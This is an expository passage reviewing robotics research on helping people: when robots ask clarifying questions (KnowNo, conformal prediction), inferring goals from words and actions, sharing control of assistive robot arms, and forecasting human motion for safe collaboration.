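This rule needs a reliable probability, and language models are often confident when they are wrong. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) address this problem with KnowNo, a method for robots given ambiguous instructions. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then scores each option, and KnowNo keeps those that score at or above a threshold. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help.

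Suppose the partner says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are three bowls on the counter. The model gives the plastic bowl a score of 0.55, the metal bowl 0.35 and the glass bowl 0.10. Only the plastic and metal bowls score above the threshold of 0.2, so the robot asks which of the two she means. If the scores were 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the robot would take the plastic bowl without asking.

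The threshold comes from conformal prediction. The researchers collect 400 example scenarios, label the correct option in each and look at the score the model gave it. For a target of 85%, they set the threshold so that the correct option reaches it in slightly more than 85% of the examples. In new scenarios of the same kind, the options kept should include the correct one at least 85% of the time, and the person can pick it out. The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, because a worse model needs a lower threshold and therefore asks more often.

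The guarantee holds only if new scenarios resemble the examples, the person answers correctly, and the robot has identified the objects and can carry out the plan. It is also an average over all scenarios, and every error counts the same, so a robot that nearly always chooses the right cup could meet an 85% target while often choosing the wrong medicine.

In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo had a target of 85% and chose the right plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% for a robot that never asked. But it asked for help in 67% of trials, and it completed only 76% of the tasks because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. When a real robot arm sorted food according to a person's partly stated preferences, KnowNo asked at least one question in 92% of trials.

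### Asking less often

Some of these questions arise from the model's weakness rather than from ambiguity in the request. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reduces them by accounting for the threshold during training. It penalises the model when a wrong action is above the threshold along with the correct one. The paper tests this in a grid world with clear instructions, such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key.

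| Target success rate | Steps with a question, ordinary training | Steps with a question, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% |

The saving almost disappears at the strictest target, where a household would want it most. This kind of training also can't replace a question about something only the partner knows, such as which bowl she wants. Another successor, *CommCP* (2026), applies conformal prediction to messages between several agents.

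Newer models don't necessarily ask when they should. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gave language models ambiguous instructions for placing pieces. GPT-5 asked by far the most questions, while the later GPT-5.5 rarely asked. This is a reason for robot designers to keep a separate rule like KnowNo's rather than rely on a more capable model to ask when needed.

### Choosing the question

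A good question rules out as many possibilities as it can on average. Suppose the partner wants one of four mugs, two red and two blue, and only one has a lid. Asking about colour always leaves two mugs, while asking about the lid identifies the mug a quarter of the time but otherwise leaves three. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) chooses questions this way but also considers how easy they are to answer, because a hard question can produce a wrong or uncertain answer and lead to more questions. For a broad request like "clean this room", *CLARA* (2026) asks a series of questions to establish what the finished room should look like.

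Sometimes the robot should look again before it asks. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) points out that a person's answer can help the robot choose among the objects it has seen but can't reveal one it hasn't. If the right bowl is hidden behind the kettle, asking the person to choose between the two visible bowls wastes their time. But the robot can't find out which medicine a person wants by looking from another angle.

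### Reading an instruction in the light of actions

In one household problem from the 2024 paper *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, the partner puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" She doesn't say how many, but the paper's system, CLIPS, brings three of each, as a person would.

CLIPS assumes that the partner has a plan for both of them and that her instruction mentions only part of it. It extends inverse planning by having a language model estimate how likely her words are under each goal:

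P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The request for cutlery fits a table for two, three or four equally well, so the plates provide the evidence. If the likelihood of her actions is 0.02 for two places, 0.6 for three and 0.1 for four, and the priors are equal, the probability of three places is 0.83.

The helper must leave its own behaviour out of this calculation. If it has been standing still and treats that as part of her plan, it could conclude that she has a goal she doesn't need its help with.

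The researchers tested CLIPS on 25 household problems and on 30 puzzles in which the partner needs keys to reach a gem. The table shows the average probability that each version gave to the true goal.

| Evidence used | Puzzles | Household problems |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

In the household problems, the partner had to put in 54% more effort with a helper that took the instructions literally than with CLIPS. One hundred people also judged the puzzles, and CLIPS's answers correlated with theirs at 0.93 for the goal and 0.96 for how to help. But the researchers designed the problems so that context would matter, and no problem had more than 12 possible goals. CLIPS checks every possible goal, which would be too slow if there were many more, and it can't ask a question when the evidence isn't enough to identify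 the goal.

### Speaking only when it would change a plan

A helper can also volunteer information. *GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024) compares what the helper and its partner believe, but counts only the differences that would change what one of them does next. A partner looking for plates needs to hear where they are, but not where the apples are.

To decide whether to tell her something, the helper predicts her next action with and without the information:

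value of telling her = sum of new × log(new / old) − cost of talking

The sum runs over her possible next actions, and "old" and "new" are the probabilities of each action before and after she hears the information. Suppose she has an 80% chance of looking for plates in the fridge and a 20% chance of going to the coffee table, where the plates are. If telling her would make her certain to go to the coffee table, the sum is log(1/0.2), or about 1.61. This exceeds the penalty for talking, 0.5, so the helper should speak. If she were already 95% likely to go there, the sum would be only 0.05, so the helper should stay quiet. The helper uses the same calculation for questions, based on how much the answer would change its own plan.

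GOMA had a speedup of 55.8% in 25 simulated household scenarios. That figure includes the benefit of its physical help, but GOMA also did significantly better than a silent helper. Twelve people then completed 60 trials, with each person working once alone and once with each of four helpers. GOMA saved them the most time, and they gave it the highest ratings.

One comparison helper shared random facts about objects. It did slightly better than the silent helper when working with the simulated partner, but no better when working with people, who stopped paying attention after too many irrelevant remarks. Another inferred goals the same way GOMA did but talked only about its own progress. Participants thought only GOMA understood their goal, so what a helper says can affect how well people think it understands them.

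### Acting so that the partner reveals her goal

Questions are not always practical, because the partner may be on the phone or unable to speak easily. A robot can instead create a moment when different goals call for different next actions, so that her next action is informative about her goal. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call such a moment a critical decision point.

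In one example, the robot infers that its partner is making either a parfait or oatmeal, so it fetches a spoon, which both need. If she then takes sugar, she is making the parfait, and if she takes salt, she is making oatmeal. By doing the steps that many recipes share, the robot leaves her the steps that distinguish them. It looks up to four actions ahead and chooses an action that is likely both to help with whatever she is making and to lead to a choice that reveals the recipe.

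The researchers tested this with a simulated partner and 30 recipes averaging 18.7 steps. Their method added 0.70 steps on average. A robot that mainly tried to gain information added 7.02, because it often did things that didn't help with the meal, and one that acted on its current best guess added 11.0. These differences are probably larger than they would be in a real kitchen. The two cooks took turns and neither could wait, so the robot had to act even when it was unsure. The simulated partner also never made a mistake or changed her mind.

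In two trials with a real robot, one of the researchers played the partner. The new method took one extra step in one trial and three in the other, while the alternatives took seven to ten.

Ghose and colleagues also used critical decision points in a game of hide-and-seek, where a robot had to catch an opponent who was concealing a route. The method worked there too, so this kind of probing doesn't depend on the person wanting to reveal their goal or knowing that the robot is trying to infer it.

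### Showing what the robot intends

A partner who knows what the robot is about to do can keep out of its way or stop it before it makes a mistake. In 2013, Anca Dragan and colleagues distinguished predictable motion, which matches what someone who knows the robot's goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets someone who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly. If two cups stand side by side, a straight reach for the left one is predictable, but at first it looks much like a reach for the right one. A legible reach curves out to the left early, which takes slightly longer but makes the target clear. In effect, the robot considers what goal an observer would infer from its movement and picks a movement that would lead them to the right one.

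In *Visual Proactivity*, Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026) went further and used a robot's movement to suggest a change of plan. Thirty people each walked towards one of four marked places to hand over an object, while a robot came to meet them. In one version, the robot headed for where the person was, and in another for where it predicted the person would be 2.5 seconds later. In the "proactive" version, it headed for a point between the person's predicted destination and the marked place nearest to the robot. If the person didn't respond to this hint, the robot could slow down and ask.

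In 54% of the proactive trials to the two places nearer the robot, the person first headed for a place further away and then switched. In 30%, the robot gave way and went to the predicted place, and in 16%, it asked. Participants said the proactive robot contributed more to the team's performance, although these trials took 8.3 seconds longer on average. Bo and colleagues give no matching figure for the other two versions, so some of the 54% may have changed course for reasons other than the robot's hint.

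### When a signal changes the goal

One objection is that this robot changed what people wanted instead of finding it out. Bo and colleagues intended it to influence people, and one participant said that "it was guiding me by its movements". The robot treated the place nearest to itself as the best one. It is hard to call this help when the person changes her plan to shorten the robot's journey and the handover takes longer.

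Steering can also mislead a helper about its own accuracy. Suppose a robot wrongly infers that its partner is heading for the coffee table and moves that way, and she follows to avoid arguing. The robot's prediction has come true, so it may learn that she likes to eat there. The same could happen at a critical decision point if someone planning a stew sees the salad bowl already out and makes a salad instead. The cooking test could not detect this because the simulated cooks always kept to their recipe.

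People steer each other this way all the time, often without harm. Someone handing over a box usually doesn't care which side of the room she does it on, and the participants in this study had been assigned their destinations, so they lost little by switching. The result is much weaker evidence on whether a robot's movements could change a decision that matters to someone, such as what to eat or whether to do a job herself. For those decisions, a helper would do better to ask before it moves, and to give less weight to what the person does after seeing which way it is heading.

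## Sharing control of a robot arm with its user

In shared autonomy, the helper and its partner control the same body, whereas in the earlier examples each had its own. Typically, a user with limited movement steers a robot arm with a joystick, for example to pick up a cup or to eat. The robot infers what she is reaching for and supplies part of the motion. It treats her commands as both instructions and evidence about her goal, and if it misreads them, the arm pulls away from where she is steering it.

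Steering an arm through every movement is slow and tiring, but leaving everything to the robot is risky. *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) points out that a user knows to be more careful near a glass of water than near a box of tissues, while the robot may lack this information.

### Blending two commands

One way to combine control is to mix the user's command with the robot's:

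arm's motion = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

Here α is the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1. If the user pushes the arm straight ahead at 10 cm per second and the robot would move it left at the same speed, then with α at 0.3 the arm moves ahead at 7 cm per second and left at 3 cm per second.

The robot picks the most likely target and sets α according to its confidence. Dragan and Srinivasa used a simple measure of confidence, based on the distance d between the hand and the target:

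confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

The robot gives no help when the hand is farther than a distance D from the goal. If D is 40 cm, the robot's confidence is 0.75 when the hand is 10 cm from the goal. One study compared two ways of using this confidence. A timid robot increases its share of control as confidence grows but stops at a maximum, so the user always keeps some control. An aggressive robot takes over as soon as confidence passes a minimum.

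*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) shows that blending a safe command from the user with a safe command from the robot can produce an unsafe path. For example, if a vase stands in front of the cup, and the user steers left around it while the robot steers right, the averaged command sends the arm straight into the vase.

### Moving towards both cups

Distance-based blending also gives no help early in a reach, when the hand is far from everything. Hindsight optimisation, an older technique that Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell applied to this problem in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), doesn't wait for a single likely target. It scores each possible motion against all the goals at once:

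cost of a motion = sum over goals of P(goal) × effort still needed afterwards + penalty for departing from the user's command

The robot chooses the motion that requires the least effort. It calculates the effort for each goal as if it already knew that goal and would finish the job alone, much like the simplification that Fern and colleagues used for their kitchen helper.

Suppose two cups stand 40 cm ahead of the hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right, and the robot gives each a probability of 0.5. The table shows how far the hand still has to go after the robot has either waited or moved it 30 cm.

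| What the robot does | Left if she wants the left cup | Left if she wants the right cup | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 41.2 cm | 41.2 cm | 41.2 cm |
| Heads for the left cup | 11.2 cm | 20.4 cm | 15.8 cm |
| Moves straight ahead | 14.1 cm | 14.1 cm | 14.1 cm |

Moving straight ahead brings the hand closer to both cups, so the robot can make most of the movement before it knows which one she wants. If the cups were on opposite sides of the hand, moving towards one would mean moving away from the other, and the robot would have to wait for her.

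*Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) shows that, in a space without obstacles, this kind of assistance steers towards the probability-weighted average of the goal positions. It also shows that the robot can lag badly when the user changes her mind, because it has accumulated evidence for her old goal. Suppose there are two cups, and each joystick command is twice as likely if she wants the cup it points towards. After ten commands to the left, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the left cup, and she needs ten commands to the right to make them even.

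A more recent system, BRACE, also uses the full probability distribution over the user's possible goals. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* describes how BRACE jointly learns to infer goals and choose how much to assist, so that it also uses errors in the assistance to correct the inference.

### Faster, but not always preferred

Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimisation with blending in a study of ten people, all with experience in robotics. Each used two joysticks to make a robot arm grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. People were significantly faster (p = 0.006) and gave significantly less input (p = 0.021) with hindsight optimisation than with blending.

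Even so, they leaned towards blending. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimisation), although with so few people the difference from neutral was not statistically significant. They also felt more in control with blending. One participant said they were a little faster with hindsight optimisation but disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

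The recordings suggest why opinions differed. Some people who preferred hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the moving and only nudged it towards the right object. One of them never steered in the direction of the three objects, because the robot was already moving that way. People who preferred blending often steered against the robot, which suggests they wanted to reach the object by a different route.

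People's preference for strong assistance also depends on whether the robot picks the correct target. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, eight students controlled a robot by moving their own arms, and the robot either headed for the correct object or started towards the wrong one. Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and a wrong target added about 30 seconds. On hard tasks with the correct target, everyone was faster with aggressive assistance and preferred it. When the target was wrong, they clearly preferred timid assistance. On easy tasks with the correct target, some chose timid assistance even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

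Studies of people with disabilities also show that less effort doesn't always mean more satisfaction. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) gave ten people with spinal cord injuries a wheelchair-mounted arm for three weeks. Some steered the arm themselves, while others supervised it as it worked autonomously. By the end, both groups took about the same time and the supervisors put in much less effort, but they weren't correspondingly more satisfied. The group that steered had also improved a lot with practice, so autonomy would have looked better in a first-day comparison than it did later.

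In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), people controlled a mobile robot at home through electrical signals from their muscles. Shared autonomy saved the most time when the robot had to cross several rooms or line up with a distant object. When users could see the object clearly from nearby, steering the robot themselves was sometimes just as fast. By the last day, shared autonomy was faster and people rated it easier to use, with a similar workload.

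Some of the user's remaining effort may be unnecessary. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) points out that users can't see which goal the robot has inferred, so they keep steering even when it could finish alone. It proposes that the robot move clearly towards the inferred object, like the legible reaches described in the previous section. This conflicts with hindsight optimisation at the start of a reach, because a hand moving between two cups doesn't show which one the robot has inferred is more likely.

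### When the right goal isn't on the list

Both ways of sharing control usually start from a fixed list of goals. If the user wants something else, Bayes' rule still makes the probabilities of the listed goals add up to one. Suppose she steers the arm towards a bowl that isn't on the list, and her movements have a likelihood of 0.001 if she wants the left cup and 0.00001 if she wants the right one. Her movements fit neither cup well, but the robot's belief that she wants the left cup rises to 0.99.

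Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, demonstrated this with a simulated arm that had two known goals. When they steered it perfectly towards a third, its belief in one of the known goals quickly rose to 1. A robot that set its share of control by this belief would have given the user no control. Distance-based blending also failed, because the path to the third goal passed close to a known one, where the robot took over and the user had to fight it.

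A camera can add every visible object to the list, as VOSA does in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025). In the paper's tests, methods with a wrong or missing list performed poorly and frustrated users. But a list of objects doesn't cover everything a person might do with them, such as pouring a cup out instead of setting it down.

### Lowering confidence when nothing fits

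The robot can also check whether any goal on its list explains the user's behaviour. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) does this with β, the rationality parameter from inverse planning. Most methods fix β in advance, but this one estimates it along with the user's goal. The estimate is high for a goal when her behaviour is nearly ideal for it, so if it is low for every goal, the list probably lacks the right one. The robot can then ask her what she wants or avoid learning from that input.

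In one experiment, a robot arm carried a cup of coffee. The robot could represent preferences for moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop. When 12 people guided the arm around the laptop, the robot had high confidence in the correct preference for ten of the demonstrations. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, a preference the robot couldn't represent, it had low confidence in every preference it could represent.

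The check failed when a known preference happened to fit the person's movements. From another starting position, some people who were trying to keep the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that they cared about the laptop. A longer list of preferences can make this mistake more likely because it gives the robot more ways to explain the same movement.

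In a second experiment, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it while it moved. The robot compared each push with the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the things it knew about. Someone who turns the cup upright may also lower it slightly, but the robot should not conclude that they want it lower, because that is an inefficient way to lower a cup. With this check, the robot learned significantly fewer wrong lessons from corrections it couldn't represent, and it did no worse with those it could. Participants noticed the reduction in wrong lessons but didn't rate the robot as significantly better at doing the task their way. Lowering the robot's confidence keeps it from drawing a false conclusion but doesn't help it work out what the person wanted.

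Zurek and colleagues applied the idea to shared control. For each goal, they measure the wasted effort: the effort so far, plus the least effort needed to finish, minus the least effort needed from the start. In its simplest form, the confidence is

β = (number of time steps × number of directions of control) / (2 × wasted effort)

and the user's share of control is 1/β, or all of it if β is below 1. Take 20 time steps and three directions of control. If the user has wasted 5 units of effort for the most likely goal, β is 6 and she keeps a sixth of the control. If she has wasted 60 units, β is 0.5 and the robot leaves the steering to her.

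Eleven people tested this method by controlling a simulated arm with a keyboard. When the robot knew the goal, the method worked as well as distance-based blending and better than no help. For a goal and a pouring task that the robot didn't know, people made significantly fewer errors and pressed fewer keys than with blending, and did about as well as without help. They then demonstrated each new task five times, and after learning from these demonstrations, the robot reduced their effort on both tasks.

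Blending scored best on one measure of efficiency in the pouring task, but Zurek and colleagues explain that this was because it pulled people smoothly towards the wrong goal and prevented them from pouring. They also warn that very unsteady steering towards a known goal could look like a new task. Users with a tremor might then lose the robot's help when they need it most.

### Proposing goals for a new scene

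Language models can suggest goals that no designer listed. *CASPER* (2025) uses a vision-language model to infer a user's goal from how she steers the robot, and the robot carries out the task once she confirms the guess. But *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) notes that the top guess from such models often switches back and forth, the same problem that made the helpers in *MindZero* keep changing direction.

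*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a particle filter. The language model receives a written description of the scene and a history of completed and rejected goals. It then proposes next goals, each consisting of an action and an object, such as "open the oven". If the user opens the oven, the model might later propose putting food in it.

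The system queries the model many times in parallel and groups proposals that mean the same thing. It stops going through them when

1 − (number of goals proposed only once / total number of proposals)

reaches at least 0.95. For instance, 20 proposals are enough if only one goal among them has come up just once. The system discards such one-off goals, and each remaining goal starts with a probability equal to its share of the remaining proposals. In a cluttered kitchen the model's proposals vary more, so the list grows longer.

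The joystick then updates these probabilities. For each goal, the system works out how the robot would move and compares the direction with the user's command, averaged over one second:

likelihood ∝ exp(β × (cosine of the angle between them + 1))

The cosine is 1 when the directions match, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they are opposite. With β = 1, a command pointing straight at one goal and at a right angle to another multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 2.7. No goal's probability can exceed 0.95, which makes it easier for the user to change her mind. In the earlier example with two cups, she would need five commands instead of more than ten to reverse the robot's belief.

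If the robot's motion for every goal on its list points more than 90 degrees away from the user's command, the system gives her full control and looks for new goals. This check is cruder than estimating β because it uses only the direction of movement. It will often miss a user reaching for an unlisted bowl, because she will also be moving roughly towards something on the list.

To turn a goal into motion, the language model writes a short program from basic functions, such as moving the hand to a given position. The program for opening an oven lines the gripper up with the door and pulls. The robot starts assisting when a goal's probability passes 0.8, and even then α is only 0.1, so the user can easily overrule the robot. She always controls the gripper. The system records how she completes each task and uses the recording to write or improve the program for next time.

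Twelve people tried four ways of controlling the arm: the new method, CASPER, plain joystick control, and SAPS, which blends the user's steering with a pretrained robot model and requires the user to say their goal aloud. In two scenes, the researchers prepared SAPS with demonstrations and gave CASPER and the new method relevant programs. The new method succeeded more often and took less time than SAPS or CASPER. Participants complained that SAPS resisted their steering and that CASPER kept interrupting with wrong guesses.

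The third scene had no prepared programs, so on the first attempt people had to steer through each task themselves. By the third attempt, everyone succeeded with the new method, compared with about 67% for SAPS. But people repeated these tasks only with the new method, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Compared with plain joystick control, the new method had similar success rates and total times, but people spent less of that time steering. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred it, and one preferred the plain joystick. The robot's share of control was small, which may help explain why so few objected to it. The study doesn't show how well the method would work for its intended users, since the participants came from a university campus and were 22 years old on average. The robot also didn't have to recognise the objects, because they had markers on them.

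## Forecasting a person's movements so that a robot can work beside them

With shared control, a robot arm moves mostly where its user steers it. A robot that works beside a person moves by itself, so it also has to keep out of her way, and knowing her goal isn't enough for that. If she reaches for the salt while the robot reaches for the pepper, the robot has to estimate where her elbow will be in half a second.

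### Three time spans

Researchers forecast people's behaviour over different time spans because a robot's actions take different amounts of time. Its arm can stop in a fraction of a second, but fetching a tool may take ten seconds.

| Forecast | How far ahead | Typical input | Output | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body pose | up to about a second | positions of the joints over the last 0.4 to 2 seconds | positions of the joints at each coming moment | distance from the true positions |
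| Path or reach target | a few seconds | path of the hand or body, positions of objects | a path, or a probability for each target | distance at the end of the path, share of targets right, how early the forecast is right |
| Next action | seconds to minutes | progress through the current action, usual order of steps | what she will do next and when | share of actions right, timing error, time spent waiting |

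An accurate forecast is of little use if it covers the wrong span of time. The robot arm in *Proactive Human-Robot Co-Assembly*, for example, recognised which block its partner wanted, but too late to reach it before she did.

### Measuring the error

The standard measure for body pose is the mean joint position error:

error = sum of the distances between predicted and actual joint positions / number of joints

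If a forecast is wrong by 10 mm at the shoulder, 30 mm at the elbow and 110 mm at the wrist, the average error is 50 mm. This is less than half the error at the wrist, which is the part most likely to touch the robot.

Prediction errors grow quickly the further ahead a model forecasts. *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Lin and Cui, 2026) tested a model called AINet on recordings of people near robots. In a kitchen with a robot arm, its average error was 5.5 mm when predicting a tenth of a second ahead and 47 mm when predicting one second ahead. The one-second error was 79 mm in factory work and 100 mm in encounters with a four-legged robot. Among those encounters, it ranged from 40 mm, when people followed the robot and then avoided it, to 209 mm, for one kind of collision.

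These figures are hard to judge without a simple baseline for comparison. One baseline assumes that the person keeps still, and another that every joint keeps moving at its present speed. Suppose a hand travels 40 cm to a cup in one second, speeding up smoothly until halfway and then slowing down. Halfway there, it is moving at about 75 cm per second. Half a second later it will be at the cup, but the first baseline puts it 20 cm short and the second 17.5 cm beyond.

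A learned forecaster should at least beat these two baselines, but some don't. In *ManiCast* (Kedia, Dan and colleagues, 2023), a robot stirred a pot and pulled back whenever a person reached in to add vegetables. With one forecaster, trained on more than 40 hours of people moving around alone, the robot pulled back 139 milliseconds later than when it reacted only to the hand's current position. Liu and colleagues compared AINet with eight other learned models but with neither baseline, so it isn't clear how much of its accuracy comes from people not moving much in a second.

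### Predicting from the past, the goal and the robot's plan

Most pose forecasters are sequence models that predict the next joint positions from recent ones. AINet converts two seconds of movement into a combination of slow and fast waves, which helps it filter out jitter. It predicts how far each joint will move from its last observed position. More elaborate models gain little on routine movements. In the kitchen recordings, siMLPe, a deliberately simple network, had an error of 48 mm when predicting one second ahead, compared with 47 mm for AINet.

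A sequence model tends to continue the present movement, so it predicts poorly when that movement is about to change. Goal-conditioned prediction first estimates where the person is heading, for example by inverse planning, and then predicts the movement that would take her there. In the example, it can predict that the hand will slow down and stop if it has identified the right cup. If it has instead identified a cup 30 cm to one side, its forecast ends 30 cm from her hand, which is worse than either baseline.

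A robot that is unsure which object a person is reaching for can keep a separate forecast for each likely object. It shouldn't average them, because the average of a reach to the left and a reach to the right runs down the middle, where the person's hand probably won't go.

The person's next movement may also depend on what the robot does. Suppose both are about to take something from a shelf that holds two objects. A model that doesn't account for the robot may give the person an even chance of reaching for either object, so neither looks safe for the robot to take. *InteRACT* (Kedia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives its model the position the robot's hand is heading for, along with one second of both partners' movements. The model then predicts how the person's upper body will move over the next second. If the robot plans to take the object on the right, the model can predict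 that the person will take the one on the left.

Recordings of people working with robots are scarce, so the researchers first trained the model on 270 episodes of two people doing kitchen tasks together. Given one person's position one second in the future, the model learned to predict the other person's movements. It then trained on 217 episodes with a robot arm. An operator controlled the arm by moving their own hand, which gave the researchers matching poses for the arm and the operator. They trained the model to represent the two poses in each pair similarly, so that what it had learned about people's reactions to a human hand would carry over to a robot's gripper.

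In all three tasks with the robot, the model's error at one second was smaller when it received the robot's plan. The matching poses reduced the error further, and a model trained only on the robot episodes did much worse. The paper charts these results without listing the errors, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

AINet uses the robot's past movements instead of its plan. Adding them reduced the error at one second only slightly, from 47.1 to 46.7 mm in the kitchen and from 81.0 to 78.7 mm in the factory. Some other models became less accurate when the robot was added. The factory error of IAFormer, which was designed for groups of people, rose from 88 to 120 mm. Information about the robot evidently helps only if the model can account for a partner whose body differs from a person's.

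Kedia and colleagues tested InteRACT on recordings and left live planning for later. In their shelf recordings, people waited when the robot reached for the object near them. If a planner used this model live, its quickest plan could be to reach first and make the person wait. The forecast would be correct, but the robot would save its own time by delaying its partner.

### Errors at the moments that matter

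Someone cooking beside a robot spends most of her time on movements that are easy to predict, such as stirring. The robot depends on the forecast most in the few moments when she reaches into its space.

Suppose a person working beside a robot spends 95% of her time stirring and 5% reaching. Forecaster A has an error of 30 mm while she stirs and 200 mm while she reaches, and forecaster B has errors of 40 mm and 80 mm. A's average error is 38.5 mm and B's is 42 mm, so A would rank higher on a benchmark that uses average error, although B is the safer choice.

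AINet's results include a mild case of this. It had the lowest average error on all three sets of recordings, but in the collision where its error at one second was 209 mm, siMLPe's was 204 mm. A larger dataset doesn't help if it contains no such moments. *Pose Forecasting in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) describes a dataset of more than two million frames as unsuitable for forecasting collisions because the robot in it hardly moves.

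ManiCast instead changes the training, because a forecast only has to be accurate where an error would change the robot's plan. Each plan has a penalty, which rises if, for example, the arm would come close to the person. ManiCast draws half of its training examples from moments when the person's movements could make a plan's penalty high, and half from the whole recording.

They also prove a bound that shows why this should help. Let ε be the forecaster's average error in training. If the examples come from the whole recording, the average error in the robot's cost estimate can be as large as

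highest possible cost × ε

because all of the error might fall on the most costly moments. With the half-and-half mix, it is at most

2 × max(δ, highest possible cost × share of moments costing more than δ) × ε

where δ is the cost above which a moment counts as important. If the highest cost is 100, δ is 10, and 5% of moments are above it, the bound falls from 100ε to 20ε. This is a limit on how bad things can get, and ε itself may be larger with the mix because those moments are harder to predict.

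The table compares ManiCast with ordinary fine-tuning, which uses the same recordings without the mix. The times show how much earlier the robot responded than if it had assumed the person would keep still.

| Forecaster | Average joint error in handovers | Pulls back from the pot earlier by | False alarms at the pot | Finds the handover place earlier by | Handovers with the right place found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
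| Keeps moving | not listed | 368 ms | 67% | 246 ms | 20% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 31.8 mm | 203 ms | 0% | 189 ms | 100% |
| ManiCast | 32.5 mm | 247 ms | 0% | 450 ms | 100% |
| ManiCast with extra weight on the wrists | 32.4 mm | 290 ms | 11% | 488 ms | 100% |

ManiCast's average error was slightly higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning, but it found the handover place more than twice as early. The baseline that assumes the person keeps moving responded earliest at the pot, but only by raising false alarms. With a worst-case forecast, in which the person's arms might be anywhere within reach of their shoulders, the robot never got to stir.

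Finding the handover location earlier didn't make the handover faster. The robot took 3.96 seconds to get there with ManiCast and 3.87 seconds with ordinary fine-tuning, although its path was 28 mm shorter with ManiCast. With perfect knowledge of the person's movements over the next second, it took 2.87 seconds. The test had only nine reaches into the pot and ten handovers, so the 11% false-alarm rate comes from a single false alarm, and the 450 milliseconds has a standard error of 125 milliseconds.

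These tests used a real robot arm, but its partner was a recording of a person and couldn't react to it. The researchers also ran the system with two live people, who had to wear motion-capture suits in a room with ten cameras, but took no measurements in those trials. ManiCast's errors were still large at the important moments. When someone reached into the pot, its forecast of their wrist positions one second ahead was off by 169 mm on average.

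### Predicting when she will be ready

To bring a tool just in time, a robot has to predict when a person will finish an action that may last half a minute. *PACE* (De Lazzari, Terreran and colleagues, 2025) does this with a robot that helps someone assemble an IKEA chair. The robot sorts cubes until the person needs help, then holds a large part or brings an Allen key. Each cube takes about 8 seconds, and the robot can't stop halfway through one. It then needs 8 to 11 seconds to prepare to help, so it has to start well before the person is ready.

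PACE estimates her progress from the movement of her right hand. It uses dynamic time warping to match the movement so far to a reference recording of the same action, stretching or compressing time where she is slower or faster. If the latest moment matches a point 30% of the way through the reference, she is about 30% done. People hold their hands in different places, so PACE compares the shape of the movement over a short window instead of its exact position. For tightening screws, the mean squared error in estimated progress was 0.006, compared with 0.168 for an older version of dynamic time warping. PACE's typical error was therefore about 8 percentage points, or roughly 3 seconds in a 40-second job, compared with 41 percentage points for the older version.

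Every time the robot finishes a cube, a policy decides whether to take another or go and help. It learned this in a simulation based on assemblies by five people, with the aim of keeping

robot's waiting time + 3 × person's waiting time

as low as possible. The 3 reflects an assumption that a worker's time costs about three times as much as a robot's.

Twelve people then assembled the chair with three versions of the robot.

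| How the robot decides when to help | Person waits | Robot waits | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| She presses a button when she finishes a step | 37.4 s | 0 s | 112.3 |
| It uses the time since she began the step | 3.9 s | 16.7 s | 28.3 |
| It also tracks her progress (PACE) | 4.3 s | 5.9 s | 18.8 |

Nearly all of the time saved for the person came from knowing how long each step usually takes. Tracking the person's hand mainly saved the robot's time, especially before the last joint step, which followed the longest stretch of solo work. The reduction in combined cost was statistically significant (p = 0.007), and five of the 12 participants said they preferred the version that monitored their progress. The button was a weak alternative because people pressed it only after finishing, and then had to wait while the robot prepared. If they could have pressed it ten seconds before finishing,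 they would have waited much less.

PACE also had an easier problem than most home helpers. The steps always came in the same order, so the robot only had to predict when the person would finish, not what they would do next.

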